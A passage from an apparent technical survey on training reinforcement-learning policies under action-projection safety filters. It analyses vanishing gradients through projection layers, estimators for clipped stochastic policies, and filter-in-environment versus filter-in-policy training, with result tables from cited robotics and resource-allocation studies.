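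In the second task, where the optimum is $(2, 2)$, the update without $M$ keeps adding 0.2 to the proposal's first component. The proposal drifts away from the wall without limit, while the robot keeps executing the best safe action. This does no harm at first, but if the task later changed to favour slower movement, the proposal would have to move a long way back.

For a single state with its own parameters, the bias does no immediate harm if the constraints are flat and the filter uses ordinary distance. If $g$ is the critic's gradient at the executed action, a small step $\eta g$ in the proposal changes the return by about $\eta\, g^\top M g$. Under these conditions, this change is $\eta$ times the squared length of the tangential part of $g$, which cannot be negative. With a weighted distance, the return can fall. In the previous section's example of a weighted filter, the critic's gradient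 was $(-1, 0.2)$ and half of any change in $u_1$ carried over to the executed forward speed. A step of $\eta(-1, 0.2)$ then lowers the forward speed by $0.3\eta$, although raising it would increase the return, and the return falls by $0.06\eta$.

Many implementations instead take the critic's gradient at the proposed action. The critic has trained only on executed actions, so its slope at $(3, 0)$ is an extrapolation. If the quadratic happened to extend correctly beyond the wall, the slope there would be $(-5, 4)$ and would move the proposal back inside, but nothing in training ensures this. Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar (2018), in *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this update in one of their methods and acknowledged that it was not theoretically sound, because the critic's values are undefined at infeasible actions and unreliable there in practice.

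### Parameters shared between states

A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so an update from one state can move a stuck proposal in another. The barrier condition limits the robot's speed towards the wall to 1 at one metre, as before, and to 4 at four metres. Suppose a very simple policy controls only this speed and proposes $\theta = 3$ at both distances, which the robot visits equally often.

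If the best speed is 0.5 in both states, the near state contributes nothing to the gradient at first. At four metres, the proposal is safe and the critic's slope is $-5$, so the gradient from the far state lowers $\theta$. Once $\theta$ drops below 1, the near state contributes as well, and the policy settles at 0.5.

Sharing parameters helps the near state only if both states need similar changes. If the best speed is 3 at four metres and 0.5 at one metre, the far state is already at its optimum and the near state stays stuck. A network that takes distance as an input could represent both speeds, but the exact gradient would not push it toward the slower one. Updates from other states might still happen to move the near proposal, in either direction, or change the robot's route so that it no longer comes near the wall. The quadrotor and navigation examples had no shared parameters, so they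 don't cover any of these ways to escape.

When states share $\theta$, the bias from omitting $M$ can also lower the return. Suppose the best speed is 2 at one metre, where the filter allows only 1, and 0.5 at four metres. With the exact gradient, $\theta$ settles at 1, where the values of the two states add up to $-1 - 0.25 = -1.25$. Without $M$, the near state's gradient term still favours raising $\theta$ above 1, even though the filter holds the executed speed there at 1. This term balances the far state's term at $\theta = 1.5$, where the total is $-1 - 1 = -2$. The higher $\theta$ reduces the return in the far state without improving it in the near state.

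### Early reports of failed learning

Later papers often cite an experiment in *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) as the first sign of the vanishing gradient, but it compared learning from the policy's proposed actions with learning from the corrected ones. *OptLayer* placed a quadratic-program layer after the policy of a six-joint robot arm, which had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The layer enforced 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints. In simulation, the arm reached an average reward of 700 after 4,950 episodes when the algorithm learned from the proposed actions. When the algorithm learned only from the corrected actions, the arm did not learn to reach the target in 7,000 episodes.

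Bhatia and colleagues describe this result as evidence that the layer's gradient alone does not lead to efficient learning. But Pham and colleagues did not pass a gradient through the layer in this comparison. They gave the corrected actions to TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an algorithm for stochastic policies, as if the policy had sampled them. They explain that these actions were at first too far from the proposals to represent the policy. The failure came from this mismatch between the policy and its training data rather than from a rank-deficient Jacobian.

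Bhatia and colleagues did train policies through a layer. The policies distributed 32 ambulances among 25 base stations, or 760 shared bicycles among 95 docking stations, with a fixed total and limits for each station. Their layer only approximates the projection, to save time. It shifts all stations equally until the total is right, fixes any station that has passed its limit, and repeats the process with the rest. A fixed station's share has a derivative of zero. If only one station remains free, the total determines its share, so that derivative is zero too. They found that learning with the layer's gradient alone was inefficient because the network's first outputs were far from feasible, so they added a penalty for infeasible outputs. The size of this effect is unclear because they mention it only as a practical consideration, and their main results for the layer all include the penalty.

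Lin and colleagues named the zero-gradient problem and measured it. In a simulated system with 150 bicycles and five stations, DDPG with an exact projection layer made almost no progress. The gradient with respect to the executed action, after the layer, was never zero. The gradient with respect to the proposed action, before the layer, was mostly close to zero, so the signal was being lost in the layer and not in the critic.

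The constraints in this task make such losses likely. Each station holds at most 35 bicycles, so the five stations have room for 175, which is 25 more than the 150 bicycles to be placed. The feasible set is small and has five corners, each with four full stations and one station holding 10. Whenever the policy proposes at least 25 fewer bicycles for one station than for every other, the projection lands on a corner. For example, the proposal $(0, 30, 30, 30, 60)$ becomes $(10, 35, 35, 35, 35)$, and small changes to the proposal don't alter the result.

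A second task in the same paper resembles the example of the robot whose best action is inside the safe set. The policy assigned data rates to paths through a communication network in which each link could carry 50 packets per second. Latency rises steeply as a link nears its capacity, so the best rates are probably below the limit. The policy with the layer began with low rates and moderate returns, then raised its rates, broke the constraints more often and ended with a low return. Lin and colleagues blame inaccurate gradients, but a plateau beyond the capacity limit would also explain why the policy did not lower its rates again.

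### Experiments with and without the Jacobian

Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest comparison of the two updates in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*. They used TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), a refinement of DDPG that reduces errors in the critic. Both versions trained the critic on executed actions. One passed the gradient through a projection layer, and the other omitted $M$ and took the critic's gradient at the proposed action. The tasks were a two-joint arm (Reacher) and three simulated walking or running robots, including HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The actions were joint torques, and most constraints limited the joints' power (torque times angular velocity). The table gives average rewards and standard errors over 10 training runs.

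| Task and constraint | Without $M$ | With $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, torques inside a small disc | −4.65 ± 0.59 | 19.12 ± 0.30 |
| Reacher, total power at most 0.3 | 17.32 ± 0.37 | 17.72 ± 0.42 |
| Reacher, total power at most 1 | 17.44 ± 0.53 | 18.01 ± 0.18 |
| Reacher, total power at most 3 | 17.59 ± 0.32 | 16.48 ± 0.60 |
| Reacher, positive power at most 1 | 17.90 ± 0.29 | 17.54 ± 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah, total power at most 20 | 4108 ± 399 | 7053 ± 239 |
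| Hopper, positive power at most 10 | 3166 ± 70 | 3154 ± 122 |
| Walker, positive power at most 10 | 2138 ± 251 | 2837 ± 431 |

Keeping $M$ was clearly better in two of the eight cases and clearly worse in none. Under the four power limits on Reacher, both versions scored about the same as TD3 with no added constraint (17.57), so those limits probably changed few of the actions that mattered.

The disc was much more restrictive. It covers only about 4% of the square of torques the arm otherwise allows, so the critic without $M$ had to extrapolate over almost the whole square. The disc also suits the layer because it has no corners. Its radius is about 0.22 and the corners of the square are 1.41 from its centre, so the layer passes at least 16% of the tangential signal. That may have been enough for the policy to learn the ratio between the two torques.

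Lin and colleagues made the same comparison with DDPG and five training runs, and their results were more mixed. On their version of Reacher, with the same disc, keeping $M$ was again better ($-7.25$ against $-11.15$). On HalfCheetah, with the same power limit, omitting it was better (2,747 against 1,399), the opposite of what Kasaura and colleagues found. The two studies used different learning algorithms and scoring methods. Lin and colleagues averaged the last 10 evaluations, while Kasaura and colleagues scored the best version of each policy, which hides any collapse late in training. In the five-station bicycle task, where the layer's gradient almost disappeared, omitting $M$ gave only a slightly better return ($-16{,}123$ against $-16{,}686$).

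When Bhatia and colleagues added penalties to both updates, the policy with the layer did better at placing ambulances during sudden surges in demand (a score of 353 against 316) and at distributing bicycles ($-69$ against $-81$, where each lost customer subtracts one point). When demand for ambulances was steadier, the two policies scored about the same.

In all three comparisons, the version without $M$ also takes the critic's gradient at the proposed action, where the critic has no training data. Its poor result with the disc may therefore come from extrapolation rather than from the missing Jacobian. A cleaner test would take the critic's gradient at the executed action in both versions and omit $M$ in only one, as in the robot calculation.

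## What does projection do to the gradients of random policies?

A deterministic policy that proposes an unsafe action gets no gradient in the direction normal to the constraint boundary. A stochastic policy samples different proposals in the same state, and some may be safe even if the average one is not. Its gradient can be estimated from the returns of these samples without the projection Jacobian. The estimate does require the probability density of each action, which the executed action may not have.

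### Probability on the boundary

The robot's policy draws a proposed speed $u$ towards the wall from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. The filter clips the proposal and executes $\bar u = \min(u, 1)$. The standard Gaussian has density $\varphi$ and cumulative distribution function $F$, with $\varphi(1) = 0.242$ and $F(1) = 0.841$. When $\mu = 0$, the proposal exceeds the limit with probability $1 - 0.841 = 0.159$, and the robot then moves at exactly 1.

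An ordinary density gives a range of actions a probability equal to the area under its curve, so any single action has probability zero. It therefore cannot describe the executed speed, which is exactly 1 with probability 0.159. The executed speed follows a mixture of a Gaussian curve below 1 and a point mass at 1.

In two dimensions, edges and corners both collect probability. Suppose the forward speed is also a standard Gaussian, independent of the first, with the limit of 0.4 from before. The corner $(1, 0.4)$ then has probability 0.055, and another 0.104 lies along the rest of the wall, a line with no area. Gros and colleagues illustrate the effect with a Gaussian projected onto a disc and point out that the score function of the executed action is then hard even to define. Markgraf and colleagues add that the distribution of the executed action generally has no closed form.

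### The unbiased estimator

Gros and colleagues avoid the problem by never scoring the executed action. They prove that the gradient of the filtered policy's return is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x)\; A(x, \bar u)\right], \qquad \bar u = \Phi(x,u),$$

where $A$ is the advantage under the filtered policy. The score function takes the proposed action, which has an ordinary Gaussian density. The advantage takes the executed action, which produced the reward.

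Their proof replaces the projection with a smooth approximation borrowed from interior-point optimization. Instead of forbidding unsafe actions, the approximation adds a cost that grows without limit near the boundary:

$$\Phi_\tau(x,u) = \arg\min_v\ \tfrac12\|v-u\|^2 - \tau \sum_i \log\left(-s_i(x,v)\right).$$

For the robot's speed limit, setting the derivative to zero gives $u = v + \tau/(1-v)$. With $\tau = 0.01$, the proposals 2 and 3 lead to 0.990 and 0.995, so different proposals no longer share an executed action. Because the map is one-to-one and smooth, the density of the executed action $v$ equals the density of the proposal that led to it, multiplied by the determinant of the inverse map's Jacobian (here $1 + \tau/(1-v)^2$). The determinant does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of the executed action's log density with respect to $\theta$ equals the score function at the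 proposed action. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the approximation approaches the exact projection, and the formula holds in the limit.

The same result can be derived more briefly from the filtered decision process. The policy's action in that process is $u$, with its ordinary density, so the usual stochastic policy gradient applies. The advantage of $u$ there equals the advantage of $\bar u$ in the original process, which gives the formula. Filter-in-environment and filter-in-policy training therefore have identical updates for A2C (advantage actor-critic), whose critic takes only the state as input.

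The shorter argument does not need a convex safe set, a differentiable filter, or LICQ, but it does need a filter that does not itself depend on $\theta$. Gros and colleagues note that some predictive filters violate this condition. If the cost that the filter minimizes while planning contains the policy's parameters, changing $\theta$ changes the executed action even for a fixed proposal, and the simple formula no longer suffices.

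### A clipped Gaussian in numbers

If the reward is the executed speed, a small increase in $\mu$ raises the reward by the same amount when the proposal is below 1 and has no effect otherwise. The true gradient with respect to $\mu$ is therefore the probability of a proposal below 1, which is 0.841 at $\mu = 0$.

For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the score with respect to the mean is $u - \mu$, here simply $u$. The unbiased estimator averages $\bar u\, u$:

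$$\mathbb{E}[\bar u\, u] = \int_{-\infty}^{1} u^2 \varphi(u)\,du + \int_{1}^{\infty} u\,\varphi(u)\,du = (0.841 - 0.242) + 0.242 = 0.841.$$

If the algorithm instead computes the score at the clipped action, every $u$ above 1 becomes 1 in the score as well. The first integral stays at 0.599 and the second falls from 0.242 to 0.159, so the estimate is 0.758.

The error is larger when the return at the boundary is larger. Suppose the reward is 10 whatever the robot does. The true gradient is zero, and the correct estimator gives $10 \times \mathbb{E}[u] = 0$. Scoring the clipped action gives $10 \times \mathbb{E}[\bar u] = 10 \times (-0.242 + 0.159) = -0.83$, because clipping caps the largest scores and they no longer average to zero. This pushes the policy away from the wall even though every action earns the same reward.

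Discarding every step that the filter changed may look like a cautious compromise, but it does more damage in both cases:

| Rule | Reward = executed speed | Constant reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Score the proposed action (true gradient) | 0.841 | 0 |
| Score the executed action | 0.758 | −0.83 |
| Discard clipped steps | 0.599 | −2.42 |

Most algorithms subtract a baseline, usually the critic's estimate of the average return. A perfect baseline removes the error when the reward is constant, since every advantage is then zero. It does not help when the reward equals the speed. The baseline is then the average executed speed, $-0.083$, and scoring the executed action gives 0.751, slightly further from the true value than without a baseline.

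In *Marginal Policy Gradients*, Eisenach, Yang and colleagues (2018) describe updating on the clipped action as off-policy, because the policy did not sample that action from the density used to score it. The *OptLayer* robot arm that failed to learn from its corrected actions was trained this way.

### A mean far outside the safe set

In the last section, a deterministic proposal stayed at a speed of 3 although the best speed was 0.5. A Gaussian policy with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 still proposes a speed below 1 about 2.3% of the time. With the value $-(\bar u - 0.5)^2$, the true gradient with respect to the mean is $-0.006$, which points towards the safe set but is tiny. Halving the standard deviation makes it more than 200 times smaller. Policies usually become less random during training, so the plateau gradually returns.

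Markgraf and colleagues describe a method from Chen and colleagues (2021) that projects the mean before sampling and then projects the sample as well. A mean of 3 becomes 1, and about half the samples fall inside the safe set. But the gradient must pass through the projection of the mean, which has slope zero at 3, so none of the samples' useful information about speeds below 1 reaches the parameter.

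Means do drift this far in practice. In *Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained clipped Gaussian policies on HalfCheetah with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular algorithm for stochastic policies. Each action component must lie between −1 and 1, but the largest means in the trained policies reached 3 to 5 in absolute value. In five of their six simulated locomotion tasks, about 10–30% of the actions fell in the outermost 2% of the allowed range, and in four tasks with 38 or 61 action components the share was close to half.

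Lee and colleagues call this tendency "boundary action bias". The bias is in which actions the policy samples, and it can occur even when the gradient estimator is unbiased. They suggest that it reinforces itself: the policy often samples boundary actions, these earn acceptable rewards, and its mean moves further out, where it rarely samples anything else. The standard deviation also stops producing exploration, since variation beyond the limit doesn't change the executed action. This loop is not inevitable, as boundary actions almost disappeared during training in two manipulation tasks that needed fine movements.

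### Clipped action policy gradient

Scoring the proposed action gives the right gradient on average but adds unnecessary noise. Proposals of 1.1 and 3 lead to the same speed and return, but their scores are 1.1 and 3, a difference that carries no information about the task.

Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, give all clipped proposals the same score. They use the gradient of the logarithm of the total probability beyond the limit. In the example, that probability is $1 - F(1-\mu)$, and its score at $\mu = 0$ is

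$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu} \log\left(1 - F(1-\mu)\right) = \frac{\varphi(1)}{1 - F(1)} = \frac{0.242}{0.159} = 1.525.$$

This is also the average of $u$ over all proposals above 1. Replacing each of their scores with this average therefore leaves the estimator's mean at 0.841 and removes the scores' variation around the average. In an existing program, only the log-probability used for clipped actions has to change.

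With the reward equal to the executed speed, the clipped estimator reduces the variance of a single sample only slightly, from 1.249 to 1.217. It helps more when clipping is frequent and returns are noisy. At $\mu = 3$, independent noise with variance 1 in the return adds 1 to the variance of the ordinary estimator but only 0.13 to that of the clipped estimator. Fujita and Maeda found the same pattern in simple problems with one state. The benefit was small when the policy rarely exceeded the limits, and with batches of 100 samples the learning curves were hard to tell apart.

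They also ran PPO and TRPO on ten simulated control tasks, with 50 random seeds each, and compared the average return over one million steps. The clipped estimator was significantly better on seven tasks with PPO and four with TRPO, according to the p-values in their table (their text gives three and seven). The largest gains were on Humanoid, which has 17 action components. After ten million steps, PPO averaged 3,650 with the clipped estimator and 3,107 without it. On HumanoidStandup, PPO did slightly worse with the clipped estimator than without it over ten million steps.

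Eisenach and colleagues extend the idea to any filter that maps many proposals to one executed action. If the score of the executed action's distribution can be computed, even when that distribution has point masses, it gives an unbiased gradient estimator whose variance is never higher than that of the ordinary one. The reduction in variance equals the variation in the proposals' scores among proposals that share an executed action, weighted by the squared return. They tested this with a map that keeps only the direction of a two-dimensional action, such as a player's movement in a game. Their estimator had about half the variance of the ordinary one, both before and after training. Agents trained with it also won more often in the one-on-one mode of the video game *King of Glory*.

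With a safety filter, the hard part is computing how much probability the projection sends to each boundary point. This is easy for a single flat boundary if the Gaussian noise is equal and independent in all directions. The normal component gets the tail score, and the tangential component keeps its ordinary score. Where several constraints meet at oblique angles, the algorithm has to integrate the Gaussian over the normal cone of every corner where a projected action lands. The estimator of Gros and colleagues needs none of these integrals, but its gradient estimates are noisier.

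### Beta policies

A policy can also avoid clipping by never proposing an action outside the limits. *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chou, Maturana and Scherer, 2017) does this with the Beta distribution, whose density on the interval from 0 to 1 is proportional to $a^{\alpha-1}(1-a)^{\beta-1}$. The network outputs the two positive shape parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a linear rescaling maps $a$ to the allowed range. The proposed and executed actions are then the same, so there is no point mass at the limits and no need to choose which action's log-probability to differentiate.

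Chou and colleagues motivate the method by arguing that action limits bias the gradient of a Gaussian policy. Eisenach and colleagues explain that this bias depends on how the algorithm models the critic. Clipping a Gaussian policy's actions causes no bias when the critic is accurate and the score is evaluated at the proposed action, which is consistent with the unbiased estimator above.

Experimental results for Beta policies are mixed. Chou and colleagues report that they converge faster and score higher than Gaussian policies under TRPO and ACER, an algorithm that reuses old data. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, found Beta policies better on both tasks they tested, with a 63% higher success rate in a car-racing game. But in the broader comparison by Lee and colleagues, which covered eight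 tasks with PPO, Beta policies came last. The table gives the combined normalized scores from that comparison for two initial standard deviations.

| Policy | Initial deviation 0.5 | Initial deviation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped Gaussian, ordinary estimator | 0.609 | 0.373 |
| Clipped Gaussian, clipped estimator | 0.679 | 0.604 |
| Beta | 0.311 | not run |
| Gaussian squashed by a hyperbolic tangent | 0.451 | 0.549 |
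| Truncated Gaussian | 0.554 | 0.435 |
| Truncated Gaussian, narrower near the limits | 0.747 | 0.812 |

The last method, Lee and colleagues' own, cuts the Gaussian off at the limits and reduces its spread as the mean approaches one of them. Many differences on individual tasks were within the reported errors, and the ranking varied by task. For example, the Beta policy had the highest average on Humanoid (4,102, against 3,059 for the ordinary clipped Gaussian).

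Beta policies are probably poor at choosing extreme actions. *Exciting Action* (2024), a study of simulated muscle-driven walking, describes the common practice of adding 1 to both shape parameters so that the density has a single peak. If such a policy has a mean of 0.95 on the unit interval, its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.048, so it must almost stop exploring to stay near the limit. A clipped Gaussian can choose the limit itself with high probability while remaining broad. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns of numerical problems near the limits, where the logarithms in the Beta density become very large.

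Beta policies suit limits on individual actuators. But a safety constraint that combines several action components cuts diagonally through the box of allowed values. Projecting unsafe Beta samples onto the safe set again puts probability mass on its boundary. Sampling directly inside the safe set avoids this.

### Likelihood ratios in PPO

PPO uses each batch of data for several updates. It corrects for the policy's changes during these updates by weighting each advantage by the ratio $\pi_{\text{new}}(u \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(u \mid x)$. PPO must evaluate both densities at the proposed action $u$. It also stops increasing the probability of a good action once the ratio passes a limit, typically 1.2.

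Suppose the mean moves from 0 to 0.1. The probability of executing the limit speed rises from 0.159 to 0.184, a factor of 1.16. Over the clipped samples, the ratios of new to old density at the proposed actions average to exactly this factor. Evaluating both densities at the clipped action instead gives 1.10 for every clipped sample.

Many programs save the log-probability when the policy samples an action, then compute the new log-probability from the action in the data buffer. This causes a worse error if the filter has overwritten that action, because the two log-probabilities then refer to different actions. With a mean of 0 and a proposal of 2, the probability ratio is $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ before the policy has changed. If the outcome was good, PPO's clipping then removes the sample's gradient because the ratio is above the limit. If the outcome was bad, the sample gets 4.5 times its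 proper weight.

*FAITH* (2026) trains a policy under a learned filter and follows the correct rule. It computes PPO's ratios from the proposed actions and the returns from the filtered trajectories, and it keeps the filter fixed during each policy update. *SafeExplorer* (2026) handles a different kind of intervention, in which a separate recovery policy takes control for some steps. It leaves those steps out of the score-function sum and proves that the resulting gradient is unbiased. This does not conflict with the −2.42 in the table above. When the state alone determines which policy acts, the main policy's sample has no effect on a recovery step, so that step contributes no score term. Under a projection, the proposed action still influences the executed action or at least determines whether the filter intervenes.

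### Entropy and replay in SAC

SAC (soft actor-critic) learns from a replay buffer of old transitions and adds a bonus for randomness, proportional to $-\log \pi_\theta(u \mid x)$. On average, the bonus is proportional to the policy's entropy, a measure of its spread. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the buffer stores both the action the policy proposes and the filtered action that is executed. The critic takes the executed action, and the entropy bonus uses the log-probability of the proposed one.

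Computing the entropy bonus from the executed action would reward the policy for proposing unsafe actions. For the robot's Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the correct bonus, computed from the proposed action, averages 1.42 wherever the mean is. Computed from the executed action, which is clipped to the limit, the bonus averages about 2.9 when the mean is 3 and 8.9 when the mean is 5, so it grows as the policy moves further past the limit. The correct bonus has a milder flaw, since it also rewards randomness that the filter removes. A policy whose proposals all lie beyond the limit gets the full bonus even though the robot always moves at the same speed.

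Unlike the score-function methods above, SAC's actor update writes the sample as $u = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, with standard Gaussian $\varepsilon$, and differentiates the critic through the sample. *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2024) needs a more elaborate derivative because a Beta sample cannot be written so simply. When the policy includes a filter, the gradient also passes through the projection, so the Jacobian $M$ appears again. In the clipped example, each sample below the limit contributes 1 and each clipped sample contributes 0, so the average is again 0.841. *SAFTER* (2026) trains SAC through a filter, so each sample's gradient loses the component normal to the active constraint in the same way.

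The critic's training target also needs a consistent choice of action. The target includes the critic's value at the next step, and *SAFTER* passes the next proposal through the same filter before computing that value. Otherwise, the critic would have to extrapolate to unsafe actions. In the example with the best speed of 0.5, a proposal of 3 has a true value of $-0.25$. If the critic's quadratic extended beyond the wall, the critic would return $-6.25$, and later updates would carry the error back to earlier states.

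A critic that takes proposed actions can also work, provided that the buffer and the target both use them. But if the filter changes during training, the same proposal leads to a different executed action, and the stored transitions become wrong. Transitions recorded with the executed action stay valid, because the robot's response to that action does not depend on the filter.

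## What changes when the filter counts as part of the environment?

TD3 and similar algorithms can treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy, and the two implementations differ by only a few lines of code. In both, each step produces a proposed action $u$, an executed action $\bar u$, a reward $r$ and a next state $x'$. Training then moves the critic's estimate towards the Bellman target, which is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the critic's estimate for the next step.

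| | Filter in the environment | Filter in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | $q(x, u)$ | $q(x, \bar u)$ |
| Bellman target | $r + \gamma\, q(x', \pi_\theta(x'))$ | $r + \gamma\, q(x', \Phi(x', \pi_\theta(x')))$ |
| Actor's update | $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\, \nabla_u q(x, u)$ | $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\, M\, \nabla_{\bar u} q(x, \bar u)$ |

The projection Jacobian $M$ appears only in the actor's update on the right. Computing the target on the right also requires the projection, but not its derivative, and *SAFTER* switches off gradient propagation for that step.

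When the filter is part of the environment, the program runs it only when the system acts and never differentiates it, which allows a wider choice of filters. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a filter for quadrotors and a small racing car. The filter solves a mixed-integer program, which would be awkward to differentiate. Of the eight general-purpose projection methods the survey lists, seven train on the proposed action and one trains on the executed action.

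In the filtered decision process, the proposed action determines the probabilities of the reward and next state, so its value is well defined and a critic can learn it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead recommends training the critic on executed actions, because it would otherwise credit outcomes to actions that never reached the system. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* calls a critic trained only on proposals "off-transition" for the same reason. Both are right about the original system, where the filter is not part of the environment.

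When the filter counts as part of the environment, many proposed actions lead to the same outcome. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) correctly points out that this makes the policy gradient less informative. The paper also argues that it makes the critic ambiguous and may bias its estimates, but proposals with the same outcome have the same true value, and a critic can represent a constant without bias.

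### The flat critic

Write $q_E$ for the exact critic with the filter in the environment and $q_P$ for the exact critic with the filter in the policy. Proposing $u$ in the first case has the same consequences as executing $\Phi(x,u)$ in the second, so

$$q_E(x, u) = q_P(x, \Phi(x, u)), \qquad \nabla_u q_E(x, u) = M\, \nabla_{\bar u}\, q_P(x, \bar u).$$

With exact critics, the two actor updates in the table are therefore equal, so moving the filter into the environment does not remove the effect of action aliasing. The critic's slope now has no normal component, whereas before, multiplying by $M$ removed it.

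Markgraf and colleagues prove that the exact value and the advantage are constant along every outward normal ray from the boundary of the safe action set. They call this a flat-lining critic. At a corner, the constant region is the whole normal cone. Some filters replace every unsafe proposal with a fixed fallback action instead of the nearest safe one. As Cao and colleagues point out, the executed action then doesn't depend on the proposal, so the exact critic is flat in every direction wherever the filter intervenes.

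### How an inaccurate critic can help

Differentiating through the projection uses the exact $M$, so it always removes the normal component, however accurate the critic is. When the filter is part of the environment, the critic only approximates the flat region, so its estimate may not be completely flat there. Markgraf and colleagues therefore suggest that an imperfect critic may reduce the problem.

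The robot's speed towards the wall shows how. The limit is 1, and the value of an executed speed is $-(\bar u - 0.5)^2$. As a function of the proposed speed, the exact value peaks at 0.5, falls to $-0.25$ at the limit, and stays there for all faster proposals. Suppose the critic is a quadratic, fitted by least squares to the exact values at proposals spread evenly between $-1$ and 3. It cannot follow the kink at the limit, so the downward slope just below the limit carries over to faster proposals. At a proposal of 3, the exact slope is zero, but the fitted slope is $-0.81$, which points towards the safe set.

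If the critic never changed, the proposal would stop at 1.47, where the fitted quadratic peaks. The robot would still execute a speed of 1 and gain nothing. But if the algorithm collects new proposals within 1 of that point and refits the quadratic, the slope there is $-0.11$, and the proposal keeps moving inward. The fitting error is useful because it spreads information about safe actions into a region where the exact critic has none.

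The same mechanism can push the policy the wrong way. A straight line fitted to the original data has a slope of $+0.25$, because very low speeds have much worse values (down to $-2.25$) than the limit does. Following this slope would move the proposal further from the safe set, although the best speed is below the limit. Neural networks are more flexible than either curve, but their slope in the flat region also depends on the network and the data, and it may not point toward a better safe action.

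The help also depends on having data from both sides of the boundary. If all proposals in a state lie between 2 and 4, all have the value $-0.25$, and both the quadratic and the straight line fit them perfectly with zero slope. Exploration noise must sometimes move a proposal into the safe set before either fit can have a nonzero slope. A more accurate critic would also reproduce the flat region more closely, so improving the critic can weaken the actor's learning signal.

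Markgraf and colleagues saw this in the single-state quadrotor test from the earlier section on vanishing gradients. With the filter in the environment, the learned critic was so flat that the proposed action never entered the safe set, and the executed action was not the best one either. In their navigation test, where the best safe action lay on the boundary, the proposed action again stayed outside the safe set but ended on the normal ray from the best safe action, so the filter executed that action. The policy trained through the projection got stuck at a corner.

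### When both arrangements make the same update

For A2C, the two arrangements give the same updates even when the critic is inaccurate. Its critic $v$ takes only the state as input. It usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the critic's one-step prediction errors:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma v(x_{t+1}) - v(x_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma \kappa)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

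The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly later errors lose weight. Neither formula contains an action.

Markgraf and colleagues prove the equality by following the updates one at a time. Both programs start with the same network parameters and the same random numbers. They sample the same proposals, the filter makes the same corrections, and the system passes through the same states and rewards. The critics therefore have the same loss and gradient, and the advantages are equal. Both programs also evaluate the score function at the proposed action. The proposal is the action when the filter is in the environment, and the unbiased estimator of Gros and colleagues uses the proposal when the filter is in the policy. The actors therefore also make the same update, and the argument repeats from the new parameters.

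Markgraf and colleagues leave PPO out of their proof, but the same reasoning applies to PPO if the critic takes only the state as input and the program computes the likelihood ratios at the proposed actions.

The argument fails for TD3 because its critic takes an action as input. As long as every proposal is safe, $u = \bar u$ and $M = I$, so the two programs still agree. Once the filter changes an action, one critic fits the outcome to $u$ and the other fits it to $\bar u$, so their parameters diverge, and then the policies do too. By the chain rule above, exact critics would make the actor updates equal, so any gap between the two versions of TD3 comes from how the critics approximate the values. Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements.

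### Four tasks without remedies

To measure the gap, Markgraf and colleagues trained TD3 and A2C in both arrangements on four simulated tasks:

- **Pendulum.** The policy sets one action to hold a pendulum upright.
- **Quadrotor.** The policy sets two thrusts to hold an aircraft at a fixed point in a vertical plane, despite random disturbances.
- **Energy management.** The policy controls a battery and a heat pump in a building. The reward falls with electricity costs and with the squared distance from a target temperature, and the indoor temperature must stay between 18 and 24 degrees.
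- **Navigation.** The policy accelerates a point through a plane with three obstacles, at least one of which lies between the start and the goal.

In the first two tasks, safety and performance mostly agree, because the safe set of states is centred on the position the policy has to hold. In the navigation task they conflict, because the shortest path runs close to an obstacle. In the energy task, their agreement depends on whether cost or comfort matters more at the time.

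Each result comes from 7 training runs, each tested on 10 random seeds. Markgraf and colleagues used interquartile means, which average the middle half of the scores, with 95% bootstrap confidence intervals for their main comparison. The table shows the ordinary means and standard deviations from their appendix, with the average number of filter interventions in brackets. None of these versions includes a penalty or any other remedy.

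| Task | TD3, filter in the environment | TD3, filter in the policy | A2C, either arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.52 ± 7.24 (0.01) | −10.52 ± 7.41 (4.13) | −177.09 ± 31.28 (170.03) |
| Quadrotor | −49.43 ± 6.76 (194.23) | −66.34 ± 16.76 (199.71) | −66.09 ± 20.09 (199.90) |
| Energy management | −16.11 ± 8.81 (17.19) | −26.45 ± 19.25 (22.99) | −14.14 ± 7.92 (17.49) |
| Navigation | −34.20 ± 20.05 (83.90) | −51.33 ± 22.97 (81.70) | −19.46 ± 19.92 (56.93) |

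A2C has a single column because its scores agree to the last digit in the two arrangements, as the proof predicts.

With TD3, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the two versions performed about equally. The pendulum has only one action component, so a single active limit removes the whole gradient. But the trained policies rarely triggered the filter on this task, so losing the gradient seldom mattered.

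On the other three tasks, Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor scores of the filter-in-policy version to several runs that failed to converge. They do not say how many runs failed, but it was probably more than one per task. The gap also appears in the interquartile means, and a single failed run would supply only a seventh of the scores, most of which an interquartile mean would discard.
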